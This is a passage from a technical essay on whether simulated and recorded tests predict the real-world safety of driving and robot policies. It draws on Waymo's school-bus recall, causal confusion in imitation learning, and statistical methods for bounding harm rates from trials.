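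Suppose the simulator predicts that the cart will come within 50 centimetres in 5% of crossings. The engineers should then count about 20 such events in 400 real crossings, and a count between 12 and 29 would be consistent with the prediction. A count of 60 would mean the simulator understates the risk by a factor of about three.

How the error changes with distance would be even more informative. If real events were twice as common as predicted at every distance, the company could apply a correction, though it should be cautious about extending that correction to injuries. If they were 1.2 times as common as predicted within 1 metre, twice as common within 50 centimetres and five times as common within 20 centimetres, the simulator's predictions would be getting less accurate as the danger increased, and the company should not use the simulated injury rate.

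The dummy cannot step aside, freeze or misjudge the cart's speed, so the company would have to check its simulated people separately, for example against recordings of workers walking near a human-driven cart.

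## Whether tests on recorded and simulated traffic predict driving on the road

Traffic replayed from a recording cannot react to the vehicle being tested. Developers of driving software still depend on recordings, and on simulators built from them, because human drivers produce recordings in enormous quantities. Their cars have also driven many millions of miles on public roads, where school districts, police and federal investigators see some of what goes wrong.

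### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

*Open-loop evaluation* compares the actions a policy predicts with those a human driver took in a recording. The predictions don't change what happens in the rest of the recording. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy controls the vehicle in a simulator or on a road, so its actions change what it observes next.

A ten-minute recording of city driving, with ten decisions per second about whether to brake, contains 6,000 decisions. If the driver brakes 20 times, the brake command changes 40 times. A policy that can observe the previous command might learn to repeat it. In open-loop evaluation, the previous command is always the human driver's, so the policy is wrong only at the 40 changes. In closed-loop evaluation, the previous command is the policy's own, so if the car starts with the brake released, the policy never brakes.

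A second policy starts braking half a second earlier than the driver did and releases the brake half a second later. Five of its decisions differ from the recording at every change, or 200 in all.

| Policy | Agreement with the recording | Behaviour when it drives |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the previous command | 99.3% | Never brakes |
| Brakes slightly early, releases slightly late | 96.7% | Brakes every time the driver did |

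An engineer who chose by the open-loop score would pick the car that stops for nobody.

### Causal confusion

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) compared the open-loop scores of trained driving policies with how well the policies drove in a simulator. Two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. The scores matched driving quality significantly better when the researchers chose the validation recordings and error measure carefully, so open-loop scores can be useful, but a low average error was not enough to show that a model drove well.

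Pim de Haan and colleagues identified one reason in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A policy shows *causal confusion* when it relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, the policy can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake. The extra information then makes it drive worse than a policy that can't see the light.

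The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises De Haan and colleagues' two-stage remedy. The system first trains policies for many guesses about which observations influence the expert, then uses targeted interventions to find the right guess. With 20 observed features, there are about a million guesses. De Haan and colleagues found evidence of the confusion in natural imitation tasks, but they validated the remedy only in simpler artificial ones. The interventions also require acting in the environment, which a company testing on recordings is trying to avoid.

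Later methods need less. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers the braking example, in which the misleading observation is the policy's previous action. Because the researchers know in advance what to suppress, their policy can learn from recordings alone. Engineers can usually choose the state in which a demonstration starts, and Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) to help work out which observations to hide from the policy. They tested the method only on two simple simulated machines. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked, and it also improves an earlier method that hides whole objects at random during training. The paper still describes causal confusion as a common problem after six years of remedies.

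The company with the warehouse cart could run a simple check using recorded observations in which a person blocks the aisle. It would change only the previous command from "brake" to "drive" and see whether the policy still brakes. If the policy no longer brakes, it is probably copying the previous command.

Even a policy that attends to the right things can lack training examples of difficult situations. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), the driverless taxi company Waymo trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest scenarios.

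These results established that driving policies should be tested in closed loop. Since then, the harder problem has been simulating the other road users.

### Replayed traffic

In *log replay*, the simplest closed-loop test, the policy drives one car through a recorded scene while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This is reasonable for a few seconds, but the scene makes less sense the further the car departs from what the recorded driver did.

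Log replay can produce crashes that would not happen on the road. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The policy detects a child near the kerb and slows to 10 metres per second. A real driver behind would probably slow down too, but the replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the test car four seconds later, so the test counts careful driving as a failure.

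Replaying recorded traffic can also hide crashes. At a merge, another driver may have made room because the recorded driver signalled. In the replay, the gap opens even if the policy doesn't signal. A company that tuned its policy on such tests could end up with one that brakes too little and pushes in too much.

### Simulated road users that respond

Engineers can program the other cars to keep a safe distance from whatever is in front of them. This prevents the false rear-end crashes, but cars that follow a formula seldom do anything surprising. A learned traffic simulator instead uses a network trained on recordings to generate the movements of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians as they respond to the test car. This network is also an imitation policy, so causal confusion can affect the simulated drivers as well as the policy under test.

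Public benchmarks for driving policies now include both open-loop tests, which compare a policy's predictions with recorded driving, and closed-loop tests, which let the policy drive in simulation. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and others showed how much the results of the two can differ on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. Their best open-loop predictions came from a model that ignored all other traffic and used only the centre line of the lane ahead. In closed-loop tests, learned policies struggled to beat simple hand-written rules.

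NAVSIM, another benchmark, is meant to provide some of the benefits of closed-loop testing without a full simulation. Its 2025 version adds artificial camera views from positions slightly off the recorded route to test whether a policy can recover from an error. Its developers report that these scores account for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulated scores, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

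Waymo runs a public competition for models that simulate road users. Entrants receive about one second of a recorded scene and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, which are scored on how well they match what happened. The score rightly rewards normal behaviour, but a rare event, such as a child running out from between parked cars in one scene among many thousands, has almost no effect on it.

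None of these figures compares a policy's results in simulation with its results on the road. A high correlation with closed-loop simulation is useful only if the simulation predicts road results, and in one robot-arm comparison, the simulator predicted success but not violations. Checking this for driving requires simulated and road results for the same version of the software. Waymo should have both, but outsiders mostly see the road results.

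### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into a driverless Waymo that went around such a bus in Georgia while children were getting off. Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by then and was adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already occurred.

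The school district in Austin, Texas, had been filming Waymo's cars as they illegally passed stopped school buses. Its lawyers counted 19 of these passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). During one pass, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

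Waymo explained the fault in its December recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

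The fault therefore came from the combination of two components, so a test of either one alone could have missed it. Log replay might also have missed it, because the recorded bus would have stayed where it was and the car would have driven past without hitting anyone. The car would then have passed the test unless the test checked whether it obeyed the stop arm. Counting crashes on the road would not have revealed the fault either, since Waymo reports that it caused no collisions.

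Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its cars drove roughly another 11 million miles before the company decided on 30 October to release a fix. The update reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 passes had another cause or drew no citation.

### Testing before the fix, and results after it

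The recall report mentions testing of the fix only in the phrase "Following successful validation". It does not state whether Waymo used recordings, simulation, a test track or public roads, or what result would have counted as a failure.

Waymo and the Austin district carried out one test together. According to a document in the Oregon Legislature's records, Waymo brought two cars to a parking lot, and the district supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*), Waymo said that it was still reviewing what it had learned about light patterns, and that its performance had already improved since the software update. Waymo therefore probably did not use the parking-lot data to validate the November fix. Such a test can show whether the car recognises the lights on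 different buses, but it would reveal the fault described in the recall report only if the software also determined that the car was blocking the bus.

Austin's lawyers objected that five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. But the videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the last cars received the update three days later. Some of the five may therefore have involved cars with the old software, which weakens these first complaints that the fix had failed.

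Later incidents are better evidence. The district's police chief told FOX Business that on 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*). Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district had counted 23 passes by late January, four more than it had counted by November. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten more in the school weeks between, so the fix may well have helped, but it did not end the violations.

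One of these failures also involved a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation of the car's software alone could not have produced this error, because it would have needed a model of the assistants and what they see on their screens. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

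In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date when Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

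Both statements could be true even if the fix helped considerably. Suppose there were 15 incidents in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the rollout, and 25 in the 50 weeks after that. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three quarters. Judging the fix requires the real counts. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post about the filing, reports that the public version conceals the total.

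Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers requires knowing their share of the traffic that meets stopped school buses, and that number is missing too. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That is about 194 a week over 36 school weeks, of which Waymo's 1.5 a week would be 0.8%. Waymo's cars broke the law less often than the average driver if they made up more than 0.8% of that traffic, and more often if they made up less.

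Waymo could have narrowed its cars' operating domain before it had a complete fix, as it did in two other recalls in 2026. One concerned cars that could drive into standing water, and NHTSA's notice shows that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. The other concerned cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. Austin had similarly asked Waymo not to drive during the hours when children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed its software updates were sufficient. Stopping during those hours would have protected the children even if Waymo's validation was wrong.

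### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle with no safety operator struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of five and ran into the road between that car and the one in front.

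Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also said that its peer-reviewed model predicted a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The claimed benefit is large, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The comparison depends mainly on reaction time. If the car and the modelled human driver both brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car hits the child at 6 mph and the human at 14 mph because the human starts braking 0.3 seconds later. A computer could plausibly react that much faster.

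But the approach speed is also a fixed input to the model. On the same assumptions, a driver who had already slowed to 12 mph because of the children and the queue, and who reacted 0.3 seconds later than the car, would have reached the child at about 2 mph. NHTSA is examining this earlier part of the drive in its inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to determine whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. Even a physically accurate simulation cannot test this if it begins when the child appears.

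### Tesla's driver-assistance software

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) require a driver to supervise them, so a crash may reflect a failure of the software, the driver or both. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after some ran red lights or entered lanes against traffic, according to a Chinese news report, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A preliminary evaluation gathers information and is not a finding that the software is defective.

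In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson describe three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly switched on. This does not establish that the software caused the crashes, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it did.

Tesla also operates self-driving taxis. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and involves no reported crashes. The agency still had to decide whether to investigate.

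### The overall safety record

Waymo's overall record is much better than its record around school buses might suggest. The company claims 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claims 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports the company's statement that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, which is essentially the same figure, since a 92% reduction leaves about one twelfth.

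These are the company's own numbers, but outsiders can check parts of them. Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, but the mileage comes from the company, and the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In a study published in 2024, the insurer Swiss Re also compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with its data on human-driven cars. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent.

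The good record and the school-bus violations are compatible, because encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of all driving and crash statistics don't include illegal passes that hit nobody. A company's injury rate could improve every year while one behaviour got worse.

Waymo's overall record also does not show that simulated tests predict driving on the road. Its system is more than an imitation policy: it combines learned components with designed features, such as the one for priority vehicles, and has remote assistants and engineers who monitor the fleet and release fixes. The low injury rate is good evidence that this whole arrangement works on average where Waymo operates. It does not show how much the simulated tests contributed, so a company that copied only the tests would have little reason to expect the same result.

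### The disclosure that would settle it

NHTSA has already asked for most of the necessary data. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) required Waymo to describe every test and simulation of its cars' behaviour around school buses, including the measures used and the findings. It also asked how many times each car had met a stopped bus. The agency asked Waymo a similar question about tests after the Santa Monica collision, but the answers appear to be redacted in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

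If Waymo published its answers on school buses, outsiders could see whether it had tested for this behaviour before the August release. Waymo could also run the 12 cited encounters through its simulator with the August software. If the simulated car drove past the bus in most of them, the simulator could have exposed the fault, and the tests missed it because of which scenarios they included or what they scored. If the car waited in most of them, the simulator lacked whatever triggered the fault, and passing tests in the same simulator would be weak evidence that the November fix works.

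Waymo could also check the simulator's prediction for the fixed software by counting illegal passes on the road, as with the cart's near misses. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If they handled 3,000 a week, and the simulator had predicted one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, Waymo should have seen four or five in the 15 weeks after the rollout. Unless the simulation had included remote assistants, Waymo would have to separately count passes caused by an assistant's wrong answer.

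## How many trials on the real machine are enough

If simulated injury rates are unreliable, the company can instead count injuries in trials of the real cart. This is simple, but showing that the rate is low enough for a warehouse takes a very large number of errands.

### The bound from clean trials

Let p be the fraction of errands on which the cart harms someone, and assume that the errands are independent. The chance of n errands in a row without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean errands, the 95% confidence bound is the value of p that would have made such a run only 5% likely:

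p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean errands | Harm rate still possible | Harm at 1,000 errands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 a day |
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | one every ten days |
| 11 million | 1 in 3.7 million | one every ten years |

The cart takes a month to complete 30,000 errands, and even if it hits no one in that month, it could still hit someone every ten days on average. Showing that it causes harm less than once per period, on average, takes three such periods without harm. Showing that it injures someone less than once in ten years would therefore take 30 years without an injury, or one year without an injury across 30 identical carts in similar warehouses.

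A good cart can also fail the trial. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 100,000 errands, ten times better than the target of 1 in 10,000, it still has a 26% chance of harming someone within 30,000 errands. With one harmful errand, the company would need about 47,000 errands in total to support the same claim. A cart that only just misses the target would harm three people on average during the month's trial.

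When some trials fail, an exact interval replaces the simple bound. ZALT completed ten of its 18 unseen tasks, which gives a 95% interval of 31% to 78% for its success rate. If the true rate were 31%, ten or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 78%, ten or fewer would be equally rare. The best comparison method completed one task, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 27%. Eighteen tasks were enough to show that ZALT did better, but too few to show whether it would complete a third or three quarters of such tasks. The calculation also treats the tasks as a random sample, although they all come from one maze.

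### The driving version

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on the market.

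Fleets have grown since then. Waymo was adding two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that rate 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so the corresponding distance is only 3.9 million miles, or about two weeks of Waymo's driving. No fleet will avoid every injury, since other drivers cause many of them, but a large fleet can measure its injury rate fairly quickly. Measuring its death rate, or the effect of a specific fault that seldom matters, takes much longer.

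### Current research practice

Robotics researchers usually work with far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for comparing policies, notes that practical constraints often limit robot-arm evaluations to 10 to 60 trials, and that papers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, one research team runs 50 real and 200 simulated rollouts per task, policy and condition, but did not derive these numbers. Even if all 50 real rollouts succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

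*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) tested an imitation method on a four-wheeled robot similar to the cart, 75 centimetres long and driving at up to 1.6 metres per second. The method learns from two small sets of recordings, one of fast driving that may be unsafe and one of safe driving that may be slow. It copies the fast driving as closely as it can while staying within the situations and actions that the safe recordings cover. It learns how the robot responds to commands from a larger set of unlabelled recordings.

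The researchers first ran each method 250 times in a two-dimensional simulator they had calibrated with recordings from the robot, with 50 runs for each of five separately trained versions. Each method then made ten attempts to drive the real robot past two obstacles to a goal. DexDICE succeeded every time and never came within 65 centimetres of an obstacle. The four comparison methods succeeded six to eight times and spent between 0.7% and 6.4% of their time within that distance.

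Seo and colleagues used the simulated runs to catch policies that might damage the robot or make a real trial unsafe. They used the real runs to test whether DexDICE could learn from human demonstrations and still work on hardware. Ten successes are good evidence that it can, but they are not evidence of a low failure rate, and the researchers do not present them as such.

Even the comparison between methods is uncertain if it only counts successes. If two equally good methods have two failures between them in 20 runs, there is a 24% chance that both failures come from the method named in advance as the weaker. The distance measure distinguishes the methods better because it gives a graded result for every run.

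DexDICE's ten paths were nearly indistinguishable, so the trials tested roughly one situation ten times. The robot made about 1,700 decisions in those runs, but they don't count as independent trials because conditions hardly change from one tenth of a second to the next.

### Trials that resemble the operating domain

The bound from clean trials applies only to conditions like those in the trials. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) apply similar statistics in a simulator. They draw starting states and disturbances at random from a stated distribution. If enough draws produce no violation, the probability of a violation under that distribution is below a chosen limit. They warn that conclusions from simulation-based testing depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent and cover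 the real ones.

Real trials can have the same problem. Suppose the main danger is meeting people at blind corners, and the cart did so on one errand in 100 during a quiet month. Its 30,000 clean errands included 300 meetings, which limits the rate of harm to 1% of meetings. In December, with temporary staff in the aisles, the cart meets someone on one errand in 20. The same evidence is now consistent with up to five harmful errands in 10,000, or one every two days. If the temporary staff also behave differently around the cart, the 1% limit no longer applies.

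Trials that share the same conditions also provide weaker evidence. If the cart is dangerous mainly on wet floors and the month had two wet days, nearly all the relevant evidence comes from those two days.

### Evidence after an update

A software update changes the policy, so the earlier trials tested a different policy. Waymo's cars had a long record on the road before the August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault. A company that updated its cart every week would collect only 7,000 errands per version, and a week without harm could not rule out a harm rate of about 4 in 10,000.

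The company can keep some of the old evidence if each version always acts the same way in the same situation. Engineers give the new version the observations recorded on the old version's errands, and count the errands on which it would have acted differently at least once. Until the first difference, the two versions would have driven the cart identically. Therefore

new harm rate ≤ old harm rate + share of errands with a difference

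If the versions differ on one errand in 100, the right-hand side is at least 1%, which is 100 times the target. The old record is therefore little use unless the versions differ extremely rarely or the engineers test the affected situations separately.

### Sequential tests

The bound from clean trials assumes that the company chose n in advance. If it recalculates the bound every evening and stops as soon as the result is acceptable, it has many chances to accept a dangerous cart by luck.

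A *sequential test* allows the company to check at any time. One version is a bet against the claim that the harm rate is m or higher. The tester starts with a capital K of 1 and updates it after each errand:

K_new = K · (1 + λ(m − Y))

Y is 1 if the errand caused harm and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the harm rate is m or higher, the bet does not make money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore stop as soon as the capital reaches 20 and reject, with 95% confidence, the claim that the harm rate is m or higher.

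For m = 1 in 10,000, the largest allowed bet brings the capital to 20 after about 30,000 clean errands, the same number as before, but a single harmful errand reduces the capital to zero. A bet half as large needs about 60,000 clean errands, and each harmful errand halves the capital and adds about 14,000 errands to the trial. Sequential testing therefore still takes tens of thousands of errands to rule out harm this rare, but a second bet in the opposite direction can end the trial of a dangerous cart early.

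The savings are larger when researchers compare policies. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a sequential test that cut hardware trials by about 45% by scoring progress instead of success or failure. In one comparison, the test established a difference in 18 trials, where success-or-failure scores would have required 80. The cart's closest distance to a person could serve as a graded safety score if the company can show how that distance relates to injury.

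Engineers can also choose their trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses statistical models to choose which combinations of camera viewpoint, table height and object position to test in at most 100 real trials. This helps estimate average performance across those combinations, but 100 trials are too few to reveal most rare failures.

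### Importance sampling

Most errands provide little information about safety because nothing dangerous happens. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for this with weights:

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

P(xᵢ) is the probability of condition xᵢ in normal operation, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tests.

Suppose someone steps out in front of the cart at a blind corner on one errand in 1,000. The engineers stage this with a foam dummy on every test run, so they weight each result by 1/1,000. If 29 runs pass without contact, the contact rate is below 10% per crossing with 95% confidence, which puts contacts from this cause below 1 in 10,000 errands. Showing the same limit with ordinary errands would take about 30,000 of them without a contact of this kind.

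That saving depends on knowing how often people step out. If someone steps out on one errand in 200, the same runs allow a rate of 5 in 10,000. The staged crossings must also be as difficult as the real ones, and they provide no evidence about other hazards.

Self-driving researchers have used importance sampling in simulation, where they can repeat dangerous scenes without hurting anyone. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that the real mix of environments is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantees.

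### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

Badithela and colleagues developed SureSim, which uses a few real trials to correct the average of many simulated ones. The engineers pick some errands at random and run each of them both on the real cart and in the simulator. They also run many more in the simulator alone. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ

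Yᵢ is the real result of paired errand i, and fᵢ is its simulated result. There are n pairs and N additional simulated errands, whose results are fⱼ. The first average, called the *rectifier*, corrects the simulator's bias.

Suppose 96% of 10,000 simulated errands succeed. Of 100 paired errands, 97 succeed in the simulator and 92 in reality. The rectifier is −5 percentage points, so the estimate is 91%. The estimate's precision depends on whether the simulator fails on the same errands as the real cart. The table compares two simulators with these success rates.

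| Result on the 100 pairs | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 8 | 8 |
| Simulated failures | 3 | 3 |
| Errands that failed in both | 3 | 0 |
| Variance of Y − f | 0.048 | 0.108 |
| Margin of error of the estimate | 4.3 points | 6.4 points |

The 100 real results alone have a variance of 0.074 and a margin of error of 5.3 points. With simulator A, the company obtains the precision of about 154 real errands from 100. With simulator B, it would do better to ignore the simulator, even though both simulators have the same success rate. However many simulated errands the company adds, the method saves nothing unless

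Var(Y − f) < Var(Y)

If simulated results vary as much as real ones, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between the paired results.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 real trials at a time. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested on other objects, the correlation between paired simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 points. Without simulation, they would have needed over 25% more real trials to get an interval that narrow. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%.

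When the researchers excluded the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but did not predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail. Running more simulations cannot solve this problem because it does not remove the uncertainty in the rectifier.

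The method works even less well for rare harm. Suppose 100 paired errands and 10,000 simulated ones all pass without harm. The rectifier is zero, but up to 3% of real errands could still cause harm that the simulator misses. Reducing that figure to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harm-free pairs, each of which includes a real errand.

### Dejavu's guarantee across updates

Dejavu, the method by Tangri and Calliess, judges each new policy by reweighting recordings of the policy already in use. For each recorded run, it calculates

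X = Σₜ γᵗWₜcₜ, with Wₜ = Πᵢ₌₀ᵗ π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ)/π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count less. Wₜ is the product of the probability ratios for all actions up to step t. The average of X over many runs of the old policy equals the cost the new policy would incur on the same machine. Engineers use a betting test to compute an upper bound on this average from the recordings. The bound stays valid however often they check it, and they install the new policy once it falls below the cost limit. The bound does not use simulated results, so an inaccurate simulator does not weaken the guarantee.

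A 5% risk of error per test would add up over a long series of updates. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total among the tests. In the simplest scheme, the first test receives half of the total, followed by a sixth, a twelfth, a twentieth and so on. However many tests there are, these fractions never add up to more than 1. The full method also passes a successful test's share on to later tests. In the experiments, the total was 7.5%, plus 2.5% for the risk that the first policy was already unsafe. The chance that any installed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is then at most 10%, under these assumptions:

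- The cost of each step lies within a known range.
- The weight Wₜ never exceeds a known cap.
- The engineers do not train or choose the new policy using the recordings that test it, or the results of earlier tests on them.
- The first policy is safe by design, or has passed a test of its own.
- Runs are independent, their starting conditions follow a fixed distribution, and the machine and its surroundings respond in the same way throughout.

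The assumption about the cap did not fully hold in the experiments. It requires 100% of the weight to remain after Dejavu cuts off any above the cap, but the average share that remained was 80%, 92% and 98% on the three tasks. Cutting off weight makes the new policy look safer than it is. Even so, separate evaluations found that the share of installed policies that were unsafe stayed within the promised rate over 20 training runs per task.

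The "production" environments in these experiments were simulators with deliberately altered dynamics, so Tangri and Calliess have not yet shown that the method works on a physical machine. The tasks also allowed frequent violations. In one, a policy counted as safe even if it spent about 8% of its time in hazard zones, with early steps weighted most heavily.

A cart needs a much stricter limit. If at most 1 errand in 10,000 may injure someone, showing that even a harmless new policy meets the limit would take about 180,000 injury-free errands by the old one. That is six times as many errands as a direct trial would take, although the old policy would drive all of them. The 180,000 figure uses the experiments' cap of 2.7 and the simplest way of dividing the error.

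The test would also work for an imitation policy if both the old and new policies assign probabilities to their actions. The company could not use human demonstrations in place of the old policy's recordings, because a human driver's probabilities are unknown.

Long errands are a bigger obstacle, because the weight is the product of about 280 ratios. If the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at every decision and the new one chooses them 51.5% and 48.5% of the time, the cap removes less than 1% of the weight by the end of an errand. At 55% and 45%, it removes about 40%. Dejavu keeps its new policies close to the old one by penalising differences during training, and behaviour cloning would need a similar penalty. The method could therefore suit a series of small updates to an imitation policy, but not replacing an old control program with a policy like ZALT's.

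Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems run continuously, without resets, in changing conditions. In a warehouse, for example, each errand starts where the last one ended, and the staff change in December.

### Setting the number for one hazard

The company can set the amount of testing separately for each hazard, using how often the cart encounters it. With e encounters a day and a tolerance of one injury every T days on average, the number of clean encounters it needs is about

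n = 3 · e · T

The table uses a tolerance of one injury a year from each hazard, purely as an illustration.

| Encounter | Frequency | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| A forklift reverses across the aisle | once a week | about 160 |
| A worker steps out at a blind corner | once a day | about 1,100 |
| The cart overtakes someone on foot | 300 times a day | about 330,000 |

Engineers can measure the frequencies before the policy drives by recording encounters on human-driven carts. The company, its workers and the regulator should set the tolerance before they see any results.

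Staged encounters can count towards the total only if they resemble real ones closely enough. If the cart comes within 50 centimetres of the dummy in 5% of staged crossings, it should come that close in about five of the first 100 real crossings. Fifteen such events would be strong evidence that the staged crossings were too easy, and the company would have to redesign them and start the count again.

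The company can run enough trials of the forklift and blind-corner hazards on a test track, but not of overtaking. Recording 330,000 overtaking encounters without a failure would take three years of normal work, and an update during that time could restart the count. For overtaking, the company needs evidence that does not depend on counting trials, such as proof that the cart always passes people at a speed too low to injure them.

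## Whether fixed constraints can keep an unvalidated policy safe

Validating the policy by counting clean overtakings would take the company three years, but a speed limit near people would apply from the first day, whichever policy the company installs. If such limits work, the company may not need to validate the policy at all. But each constraint depends on information about the machine and its surroundings, and the constraints that restrict the cart least usually need the most information.

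### Limits on speed, energy and place

The simplest constraint is a governor that caps the cart's speed everywhere. It needs only a measurement of how fast the wheels turn. If the loaded cart weighs 200 kilograms, its kinetic energy (½mv²) is 400 joules at 2 metres per second and 25 joules at 0.5. The lower speed also makes long drives take four times as long. Capping the speed only near people would avoid most of that delay, but then the governor also needs a way to detect where people are.

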